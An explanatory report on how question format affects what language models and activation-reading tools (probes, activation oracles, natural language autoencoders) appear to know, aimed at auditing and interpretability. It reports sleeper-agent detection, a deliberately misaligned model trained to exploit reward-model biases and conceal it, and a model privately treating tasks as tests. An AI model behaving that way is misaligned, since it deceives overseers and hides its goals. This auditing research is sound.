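# How answer format changes what language models and activation-reading tools appear to know

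## The three answer formats and the tools that use them

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models on invented biographies. The models could then name details about a fictional person, such as their favourite sport, more than 80% of the time. On yes-or-no questions ("Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?"), the same models were right only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

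The gap is an effect of answer format, the form a question requires its answer to take. A language model is a program that continues text. It holds no readable list of known facts, so researchers try to find out what it knows by asking it questions. They now often study its inner workings the same way, by questioning tools that turn the numbers inside the model into sentences. The answers can affect practical decisions. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe an auditor who flags or releases a model depending on whether a score passes a cut-off. If the score changes when only the wording of the question does, the auditor needs to know which version to trust.

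### Open-ended, multiple-choice and binary questions

An open-ended question ("What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?") gives the model no options, so it must write its own answer. To grade the answers, Karvonen and colleagues searched each one for the correct word and accepted a few synonyms, such as "hockey" for "ice hockey". Other researchers use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the answer. Guessing seldom succeeds, but the chance level is slightly above zero because a model that answers "football" to every question about sport will sometimes be right.

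A multiple-choice question lists the candidates. With *k* options a guess is right one time in *k*, which makes 25% for four options and 5% for twenty. The model can write down its choice, or the researcher can ignore what it would write and work out how probable it makes each candidate, a method known as forced choice. Torrielli and colleagues do this with a list of twenty secret words. For each word *c* they add up the log probabilities of its pieces to get a score $s_c$, and then rescale the twenty results so that they sum to one:

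$$P(c) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s_{c'}}}$$

The word with the largest share counts as the answer, and its share counts as the confidence. Under forced choice, a model cannot refuse, answer vaguely or give a word that is not on the list.

A binary question allows two answers, usually yes or no, but sometimes two named options such as "walk or drive". Chance is 50% only if the researcher has balanced the questions. If 70% of the correct answers are no, a model that always answers no scores 70%. A tendency to answer yes regardless of the question is called a yes-bias, and the opposite tendency is called a default no.

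Raw percentages from two formats can't be compared directly because their chance levels differ. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy on balanced yes/no questions will be *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so 55% accuracy corresponds to *k* = 10%. By this rough estimate, the biography models behaved as though they knew 10% of the facts on yes/no questions and at least 80% in the other format.

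### Tokens, layers, activations and logits

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took apart in a widely read blog post, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its largest version turns each token into a vector of 1,600 numbers and passes that vector through 48 layers, one after another. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

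$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text. Adding it to the vector at each position gives $h'_\ell$, which the MLP, a small neural network, then transforms separately at each position. In this report, an activation is the vector $h_\ell$ for one token at one layer. The residual stream is the running sum that all the layers read from and add to.

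After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix, $W_U$, which yields a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. If "No" has a logit of 3, "Yes" has a logit of 2, and all other tokens have much lower logits, the model gives "No" a probability of about 73% and "Yes" about 27%. Someone reading the logits could notice that "Yes" rose from 5% on the previous question to 27% on this one, which someone reading only the most likely reply, "No", would miss.

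The same arithmetic gives a simple tool for reading activations, the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in that post. The trick is to apply the output matrix too early, to an activation from the middle of the model:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

The lens returns the words the model would favour if it stopped at layer $\ell$. When GPT-2 processed a passage containing "GPT-3, an", its early guesses at the next word included "enormous" and "massive", which are wrong but sensible. The lens returns only single tokens. Barez and colleagues add that middle layers may hold information in a form that the output matrix does not fit, so a poor reading is weak evidence that the information is absent. A good reading shows what one can recover from the activation, which may differ from what the model later uses.

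### Four ways of asking

The most obvious way is to ask the model about itself, in any of the three formats, which requires no access to activations. However, a model's correct statement about itself can have more than one origin. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting anything. Training can also keep a model from stating information that it uses. Karvonen and colleagues use models trained to play the game Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without ever writing it. When asked directly for the word, such a model gives a harmless reply, even though its hints depend on the word.

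A linear probe does without words. The researcher collects activations from texts with known labels, for instance film reviews marked positive or negative, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

Training sets the numbers in *W* and *b*, and *g* converts the result into a prediction. With two classes, this amounts to finding one direction in activation space and measuring how far each activation lies along it. Sometimes subtraction is enough to find the direction. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers found its direction by taking the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as the same question about doing something dangerous followed by "yes" and by "no". The detector separated triggered from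 ordinary inputs almost perfectly.

A probe's labels fix its answer format in advance, so every new property needs a new probe. High accuracy means that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Low accuracy may only mean that the probe was too simple to find the property. The probe may also have learned the task by itself, so researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. Accuracies of 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones would be weak evidence that the activations encode the property.

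In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) proposed asking open-ended questions about activations instead. They fine-tuned a language model on activations paired with questions and answers, much as others train models on pictures paired with questions. In one training example, the target model (the model being examined) is instructed to give its next reply a touch of triumphant hubris. The fine-tuned model receives activations from that instruction and a question about how the assistant writes, and learns to answer that the replies convey self-assured victory.

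Karvonen and colleagues trained on a much wider mixture of tasks and called the result an activation oracle. The oracle typically starts as a copy of the target model. One query runs like this:

1. The target model reads a text, and the researcher records its activations $v_1, \dots, v_K$ for *K* tokens at one layer, usually halfway through the model.
2. The researcher writes a prompt for the oracle, consisting of the layer number, *K* placeholder tokens (in practice, question marks) and a question in ordinary language.
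3. The oracle runs this prompt through its second layer. At each placeholder the researcher's code then adds the matching activation, rescaled to the length of the vector already there:

$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

4. The oracle runs through its remaining layers and writes an answer.

Dividing $v_i$ by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by $\lVert h_i \rVert$ gives it a size that the oracle can handle. For example, an activation of length 400 is rescaled to length 50 before being added to a placeholder vector of length 50, and any information in its original length is lost. Torrielli and colleagues also multiply the added term by a coefficient, normally 1, which sets how strongly the activation contributes. Pan and colleagues had overwritten the placeholder vector, but Karvonen and colleagues switched to addition because overwriting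 at their chosen layer made the vectors at those positions grow about 100,000-fold during training.

Their training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- 64,000 questions about system prompts, the standing instructions that give an assistant its role, with free-form answers. To a question about the assistant's tone, the answer might be "Formal and professional".
- 336,000 yes/no questions, made from seven existing classification datasets. They ask, for example, whether a review is positive or a statement true, with roughly equal numbers of yes and no.
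- 600,000 exercises in predicting the text just before or just after the tokens that supplied the activations.

Excluding the prediction exercises, about five in six training examples are yes/no classification. An oracle is therefore trained far more on checking descriptions than on producing them.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested how the wording of a question affects an oracle's accuracy, using sixteen runs in which the oracle should have been able to read a model's coming answer. The activations stayed the same and only the question changed. "What answer is this model going to give?" produced 2 correct readings out of 16, "What is the model recommending?" produced 7, and a question that named the two possibilities, walk or drive, produced 11. The paper conjectures that open prediction of an answer falls outside the oracle's training, while binary classification is close to it.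 That may be right, but the two-option question also has a much higher chance level. Random guessing would score 11 or more out of 16 about one time in ten, so that score alone is weak evidence that the oracle read anything.

In a summary that Anthropic published, the oracle's developers present it as a probe "on demand", since a new property needs only a new question. They also worry that it is too expressive. A target model's activations may encode several facts about a user without encoding that the user is Irish, and an oracle could infer this from those facts and report it as something the target had encoded. In a cruder shortcut called text inversion, the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and answers from that text.

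In concept injection, the researcher adds a known concept to a model's activations and tests whether the model can detect it. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", records the activation at the last token before the reply, and subtracts the average activation from the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The difference represents the concept. The model then receives a prompt explaining that researchers may inject thoughts into its activations. The researcher multiplies the concept vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the residual stream at a chosen layer, from just before the trial's question until the end of the reply. Control trials use the same prompt with nothing injected.

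The question combines a binary format with an open-ended one. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026), it reads, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" An LLM judge grades the replies. Lindsey counts a success only if the reply is coherent, says yes, names the right concept, and reports the detection before mentioning the word. Macar and colleagues score detection and naming separately. They can also test naming alone by writing the model's reply for it up to the name of the concept. Separate scores are useful because a model may name the concept without detecting the injection, since a vector for "bread" added in a late layer pushes the model towards the word "bread" anyway. A yes to the first question is informative only if the model says no when nothing has been injected.

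### Scoring the answers

Five measures recur in this literature. To illustrate the first three, suppose a model answers 200 yes/no questions, 100 that describe something true and 100 that describe something false. It says yes to 70 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones.

- The hit rate is the share of true cases that get a yes: 70 out of 100, or 70%. In concept injection the true cases are the trials with an injection.
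- The false-positive rate is the share of false cases that get a yes: 40 out of 100, or 40%.
- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: 70 plus 60 out of 200, or 65%. It is the only one of these three that carries over unchanged to open-ended and multiple-choice questions.
- AUC (some papers write AUROC) is the chance that a random true case scores above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. If two true cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1, the true case wins in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.
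- Expected calibration error measures how far confidence departs from the actual rate of correct answers. The researcher groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size. If 100 answers at 90% confidence include 70 correct ones, and 100 answers at 60% confidence include 60, the gaps are 20 points and zero, and the error is 10 points, usually written 0.10.

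Accuracy on yes/no questions depends on both sensitivity, which is how well the scores separate true cases from false ones, and the threshold, which is the score above which an answer counts as yes. AUC measures only sensitivity. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 40% in every true case and 10% in every false one. It will always answer no, because no is always more likely, so its accuracy on a balanced set will be 50%. Its AUC is 1.0, because every true case scores higher than every false one. A model that has no information and always answers yes also gets 50% accuracy. A result like the 55% for the biography models could therefore come from missing knowledge or from a badly placed threshold.

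AUC also does not measure whether confidence scores match how often the answers are right. Halving every score leaves AUC unchanged, although the scores may then be far from the actual accuracy. This matters for activation oracles because Karvonen and colleagues did not train theirs to express uncertainty and observed that they often answer even when confidence is low.

### Four views of the disagreement between formats

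Researchers faced with such gaps can take one of four positions on which answer to believe:

- Trust open-ended answers, because a model that writes the right word unprompted is unlikely to have guessed it, and the question gave it no candidate to agree with.
- Supply the options, because a model writing freely can spread its probability over vague or generic words and so fail to produce an answer that it would pick correctly from a list.
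- Read the probabilities and not the reply, because a yes-bias or a default no can hide a difference between true and false cases that is plain in the logits.
- Treat knowledge as tied to the format in which the model learned it, because a model that has learned to go from a name to a sport may never have learned to check a sport against a name.

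## The case for open-ended answers

One reason to trust open-ended answers is that they are hard to guess. Suppose an auditor thinks an activation oracle is equally likely to be reading a model's secret word or guessing blindly. She asks, "Is the word 'moon'?", and the oracle correctly answers yes. A blind guesser would be right half the time, so the chance that the oracle can read the word rises from 50% to only 67%. If she instead asks, "What is the word?", and the oracle correctly answers "moon", the chance rises to 99.9%, because a blind guesser picking from 1,000 common nouns would be right one time in 1,000.

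An open-ended question also reveals less about the expected answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make this point about an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. If they had asked an oracle whether the model represented the user as Russian, it could have answered yes because that was a plausible answer to the question. A description that mentions Russian without being asked about it is better evidence. They also found that rewording a question moved their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction, for instance when "Why did the assistant answer with this?" became "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?"

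Often the auditor has no list of answers to offer. Karvonen and colleagues give "What is this model's hidden goal?" as an example question for an oracle, and an auditor who could write four good options for it would already have done much of the audit. Even Torrielli and colleagues, who recommend scoring the candidates directly when an auditor can list them, turn to free text when she can't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they could have thought of the right question in the case of the Russian replies.

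### Natural language autoencoders

Their own method does away with the question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in English and then tries to rebuild the activation from the description. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the target model:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ inside a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
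2. The reconstructor reads $z$, without seeing $h$, and outputs a vector $\hat{h}$.
3. The training code measures the squared distance between the two vectors, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns to make this error smaller, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward the smaller the error is. To track progress, the researchers compare the error with what they would get by always predicting the average activation $\bar{h}$. They call the result the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

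$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

This training doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers, whereas an activation oracle learns partly from questions whose answers researchers already know. The drawback is that the error doesn't measure whether $z$ is true or even readable. In some early runs the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both halves on summaries in which another model, Claude Opus 4.5, guesses what a model reading a passage would be thinking about. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

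The descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved, though sometimes only slightly. On classification questions that a grader answered from the descriptions, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The paper acknowledges that a model with access to the original text would probably also do well on these questions, so the scores show progress during training but not an advantage over reading the text.

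An experiment with a rhyming couplet gives better evidence that the descriptions reflect something the model uses. The first line ends in "grab it", and at the line break the NLA's description already mentions a rabbit, the word Opus 4.6 later uses to end the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, with matching changes to related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. This steering made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time.

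The descriptions can also mention things that the model never writes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter summary of the work, reports that the descriptions showed Claude treating the situation as a test 16% of the time in a test of destructive coding, where Claude never wrote anything of the kind. They did the same on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On real conversations the figure was under 1%, so the NLA was not mentioning tests everywhere.

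The most relevant result for auditing comes from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They trained it on documents about an invented Oxford paper listing 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit most of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and not to admit doing so. An AI auditor had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and no access to the training data, but in under 3% without an NLA, even with other tools for reading the model's internals. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, got chocolate, and found NLA descriptions of the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

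At least 85% of the attempts still failed. The NLA had also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained traces of the invented paper, and it may have recalled the paper instead of reading it from the activations. An auditor might not mind which of these happened, but she could not rely on either. In *Activation Oracles Significantly Underperform*, an oracle trained from a model with a quirk rarely identified that quirk. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs trained on a later layer of the misaligned model mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

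### True themes and invented details

Many claims in the descriptions are false, a failure that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulation. One description of the couplet prompt quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, report that the Opus 4.6 NLA was right in 64% of its claims about the theme of a text, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. This weakens the argument that a specific answer is convincing because it is hard to guess, since the specific claims here are usually wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and checking claims by other methods.

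*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the usefulness and truth of descriptions separately, using four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. To measure usefulness, an LLM judge that saw only the description answered closed questions about the source text or picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. To measure truth, another judge compared each claim in the description with the source.

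| Target model | Classification questions right | Continuations right | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

Even a description made up mostly of unsupported claims can lead a reader to the right option almost every time. In one example, the source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader could use those names to recognise a passage about someone's real name, but would not learn the name itself.

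The likely cause is the training signal. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Zhang and Turner produced an extreme case by starting the training of an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately false statements. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for an ordinary NLA, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. In the ordinary NLA, the plausible share fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. Lek and colleagues also saw confabulation increase when they retrained NLAs on three open models, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it roughly constant for Claude. The results may differ because the open models are smaller.

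Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether an NLA's own reconstructor can tell a correct description from near misses. The correct description scored higher than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from it by one false claim, it scored higher only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. Denamganaï treated the NLA's own description as the correct one, and these descriptions invent a lot, which could explain part of the result. But a poor score against close alternatives is to be expected anyway, because the training does not require a description to rule anything out.

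Lek and colleagues reduced unsupported claims by changing the reward. They trained the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of making a single best guess as in the original method. On three models, this cut the share of unsupported claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, with little change in usefulness.

The candidates may not have been so hard to list, either. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave Claude Opus a description of the strange behaviour in each of four published NLA case studies, including the Russian replies, and Opus could guess each cause without any activations. They also found that oracles, NLAs and a third activation-reading tool were no better than the transcript at helping an AI agent predict which prompt edits would change a model's behaviour. The NLA outputs usually included both the edited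 feature and the behaviour, but they included an explicit claim that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. An auditor who has already noticed something odd may therefore be able to write a reasonable list of causes, but she has much less to guess from if a hidden goal has produced no visible symptoms.

### Vague answers and text inversion

Activation oracles do receive a question, but their free answers are often vague. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, tried the released oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks unlike those the oracles were trained on. They collected 77 answers about a model's reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic problems, and an LLM judge classed 49.4% of them as vague or generic. When they asked what the model was uncertain about, the oracle often answered that the model was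 uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any mathematics problem. Such an answer is likely to be right whatever the activations contain, so it loses the main advantage of the open-ended format.

When the oracle gave specific answers, it often made them up. For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, it said that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens. In another test, the oracle had to name the answer to an arithmetic problem from the target model's activations, taken before the model wrote that answer. For problems with the answers −8369, 909, 2408 and 138, the oracle gave "the number 10" every time. When the question was worded differently, it gave 12 for some of the same problems. Jakkli and colleagues caution that the right number may have ranked high among the answers that the oracle did not write.

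Correct answers are also hard to interpret because of text inversion. If the preceding text mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle says that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, the oracle may only have recovered the text. Its training in predicting nearby words prepares it to do this.

To rule out text inversion, Jakkli and colleagues kept the words the same and changed the model's situation. They wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a key fact. They took 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning on the complete problems and inserted them into its reasoning on the incomplete ones. The oracle saw only the activations from the fragment and had to say whether the model was missing information. It gave the same answer in both versions for 53 of the 54 fragments. It reported missing information for 59% of the fragments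 when nothing was missing and for 57% when something was, and it never named the missing fact. The target model may not represent that fact at those words, in which case no tool could read it there. Even so, the oracle often reported missing information when the problem was complete.

The largest test concerned backtracking, where a model breaks off its reasoning with a word like "Wait" and reconsiders. Jakkli and colleagues collected about 2,300 such moments and asked the oracle what the model was missing, unsure of or considering. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. They then removed every case that a language model could answer from the preceding text, which left about 5%. This filter is strict, because an oracle may have read the activations even where the text would have given the same answer. But a follow-up test also pointed towards text inversion. In 15 cases where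 the oracle had been right, they rewrote the earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, and left the words at the point of measurement unchanged. The oracle's answer correctly followed the change in 8 cases, and all 8 answers repeated a keyword from just before the point of measurement.

An oracle can also answer from what it already knows. Qwen models often withhold facts about topics that are politically sensitive in China, and Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle whether the model was hiding something. On the Tiananmen Square protests, the oracle detected censorship in 2 of 3 tries with activations and in 3 of 3 without them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations add nothing to what the input text already provides. The calculation about the secret word assumed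 random guessing, but an oracle that can recover the nearby text or already knows the subject has much better odds than one in 1,000.

The oracle seemed to do better when it was given options. Jakkli and colleagues offered it four descriptions of what the model was doing when it backtracked, and the oracle chose correctly 66% of the time. A language model that saw only the words at that point, such as "Wait", scored 47%. There were 15 questions, so the oracle answered about three more correctly. The text-only model also scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, even though a word like "Wait" reveals almost nothing, so the options themselves may have given clues.

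Free answers did well in one test that text inversion cannot easily explain. Jakkli and colleagues added a "pirate" vector to a model's activations, but kept it too weak to change the model's writing noticeably. A language model reading the text found nothing unusual, but the oracle described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". The questions had not mentioned pirates or the sea. However, an added vector may be much easier to read than an ordinary thought. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that models with deliberately trained secrets resemble this case, which would explain why oracles had seemed to perform so well on them.

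### Better training questions

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026) attribute much of the vagueness to the training data. The original oracles learned to converse from the LatentQA questions, which ask about details of a prompt. Bauer and colleagues think activations often lack those details, so an oracle learns to guess or give general answers. To replace these questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations.

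They also built AObench, a set of eleven tests for oracles, including backtracking, missing information, secret words, and a check on whether answers change when the same words come from different contexts. The scores adjust for chance, and yes/no items use AUC because the Qwen oracles tend to answer no whatever the question. The original recipe scored +0.244, and replacing only the LatentQA questions raised this to +0.310. The full recipe reached +0.435. It also used text written by the target model for the prediction exercises, took activations from five neighbouring layers, and added them at twice the strength.

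The chance-adjusted score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large improvement but still low. A separate score for avoiding hallucination rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Hallucinations at first became more common with the new questions. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to the oracle making more specific claims, which gave it more chances to be wrong. They also warn that LLM judges are noisy on open-ended answers.

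The oracle may have failed earlier partly because it was given too few activations. In the main backtracking test, Jakkli and colleagues supplied activations from only a few tokens. On a similar task with a smaller Qwen model, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with the last token alone and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was higher than the same Qwen model's score when it answered from the full text. The relevant information seems to be spread over many tokens, which would also make it hard to find with a tool that reads one activation at a time.

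Bauer and colleagues judge that oracles are substantially more usable than other tools but only marginally more capable. Their oracles trained for narrow tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them, and they note that reading a model's written reasoning often gives the same insight as asking an oracle. They still recommend oracles, chiefly for complex open-ended questions such as why a model backtracked, and expect them to be most valuable when a model does much of its computation without writing it down.

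## The case for supplying the possible answers

A free answer shows only the top-ranked reply. The oracle that answered "the number 10" to several different arithmetic problems may have ranked the right number second, but an auditor would see the same reply whether it had or not. Those who favor supplying the options think this happens often. A model spreads its probability over many wordings of an answer and over stock replies that suit almost any question, so it can have useful information about the answer and still write something else. Comparing only the possible answers with one another can reveal that information.

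### Surface form competition

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, a person wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible option. But a language model gives some probability to every possible string, and "bathtub" is a more common term for much the same thing. Probability given to "bathtub" can't also go to "whirlpool bath", which may therefore score below "puddle". Similarly, GPT-3 chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but switched to "Canada" when the other option was written as "U.S. of A."

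A list of options does not solve this by itself, because it contains only one wording of each answer. Holtzman and colleagues therefore take the probability of an answer *y* after the question *x* and divide it by the probability of the same answer after a short neutral phrase *d*, such as "the answer is:":

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid d)}$$

Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 2% after the question and 0.5% after the neutral phrase, while "whirlpool bath" has 1% and 0.01%. Dividing the first probability by the second gives scores of 4 and 100, so the rarer phrase now ranks higher. With the largest GPT-3 model, this correction raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on one set of science questions, and from 61% to 67% on the set that includes the bath question. It lowered accuracy on a few other sets.

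To test whether competition between wordings explained the low uncorrected scores, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in a dataset about causes and effects. They measured how probable each of two causes made the same effect, instead of comparing the probabilities of the causes themselves. Since only the effect is scored, different wordings cannot compete. They conclude that competition is the main reason for the low scores. Their figures support this only weakly, since reversing the questions raised average accuracy over eight models by less than one point, while the correction raised it by about three. The reversed sentences were also less natural, which may have held the scores down.

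Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out that unlisted wordings of the options can change a model's answer only when their total probability exceeds the gap between the top two options. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 55% and "puddle" 35%, all other strings share the remaining 10%. Even if they were all synonyms for "puddle", adding them would bring it to only 45%. When they printed the options in the prompt along with two solved examples, unlisted wordings could have changed at most 5% of the answers from models tuned to follow instructions. However, printing the options made some models without that tuning less accurate, even though it moved probability onto the listed options.

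Wording still affects the score when the researcher scores each answer after the question alone. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one small model on English web text and another on the same text after translating it into Spanish and back. The two texts contained the same facts in different words, but the first model scored 44.5% on a test of choosing how a passage continues, and the second scored 40.1%. When the researchers gave every option up to six wordings and counted only the most probable one, the first model lost its lead, scoring 41.5% to the second's 42.7%.

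They also reworded only the correct answers, which raised accuracy on school science questions by about 8 points for the smallest model and 14 for two larger ones. This overstates how much knowledge the original wording had hidden, because the correct answer had several chances to score well and each wrong answer had only one. Rewording only the wrong answers lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points. When every option had several wordings, accuracy on these questions usually changed by no more than two or three points. The choice of wording can therefore distort a comparison between models, but it doesn't seem to hide much knowledge in ordinary multiple-choice tests.

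Activation oracles face a broader version of the problem. When an oracle writes "secret" instead of "moon", it has not found another wording for "moon". It has given a generic reply, and Holtzman and colleagues had noticed that replies such as "I don't know" also take probability from the right answer. Here is an invented case in which the hidden word is "moon" and the auditor has a list of 20 candidates:

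| Possible reply | Probability in free text | Share among the 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| "secret" | 40% | not on the list |
| "password" | 20% | not on the list |
| "moon" | 6% | 76% |
| each of the other 19 candidates | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| all other strings | 32.1% | not on the list |

The most probable free answer is "secret". Sampling repeatedly may not help, because there is a 29% chance that none of twenty replies will be "moon". But "moon" is sixty times as probable as any other candidate, so a forced choice easily selects it.

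### Twenty secret words

Torrielli and colleagues tested whether real oracles behave like this. Their target models played the Taboo game, each with one of 20 secret words, including "moon", "chair" and "flame". They gave each model 100 prompts, such as "Hint me", and recorded activations from the last ten tokens. They then asked an oracle for the word in three different ways, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" This gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle.

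They used four oracles. Karvonen and colleagues had released two of them, for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and a third, for Gemma-3-27B, came from the research community. They trained the fourth themselves, for Qwen3.6-27B, along with forty target models for the two larger systems. For every oracle except the Qwen3-8B one, they picked the training layer with the best free-text accuracy, so the set-up did not favour forced choice.

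The grading of free answers was generous too. If the oracle wrote a whole sentence, whichever of the 20 words appeared first in it counted as the answer. Forced choice used the same activations.

| Oracle | Free-text accuracy | Forced-choice accuracy | Wrong free answers that named none of the 20 words | Share of those where forced choice found the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 98% | 40% |
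| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 100% | 39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 100% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 100% | 32% |

Forced choice was more accurate on every oracle and more than doubled accuracy on two of them. It also gave the confidence scores that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Jakkli and colleagues had suggested in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* that options might help, based on 15 multiple-choice questions, and these results are much stronger evidence for that.

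Guessing cannot explain the gain. All the target models read the same prompts, and the oracle received only their activations. Without those activations, its input would have been identical whichever word the model was hiding. If it had then always answered "moon", it would have been right for only one of the twenty models, an accuracy of 5%. If forced choice had replaced every wrong free-text answer from the Gemma-2-9B oracle with a random word from the list, accuracy would have risen from 21.7% to about 26%, but it rose to 59%.

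Text inversion cannot explain the result either, because the prompts did not contain the secret words. Reconstructing the text "Hint me" would not have helped an oracle choose the right word. The experiment is therefore cleaner than the backtracking tests, where the answer was often in the preceding text.

The wrong free answers were mostly generic words such as "secret", "password" or "yes", and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle wrote nothing in 14% of its replies. Many of these words came from the question or from the prompt that the target model had read. When the oracles were wrong, they almost never named another candidate, so the free answers gave little sign of whether an oracle had any information about the hidden word, though forced choice showed that it often did.

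Even repeated sampling missed some of this information. Torrielli and colleagues drew twenty free answers for each sample, and in 44% to 64% of cases, depending on the oracle, none of the twenty named the secret word. Forced choice still identified the word in 23% to 30% of those cases, about five times the chance rate. The cases where it succeeded are the most like the invented example, because the right word was too improbable to appear in the free answers but more probable than the other candidates.

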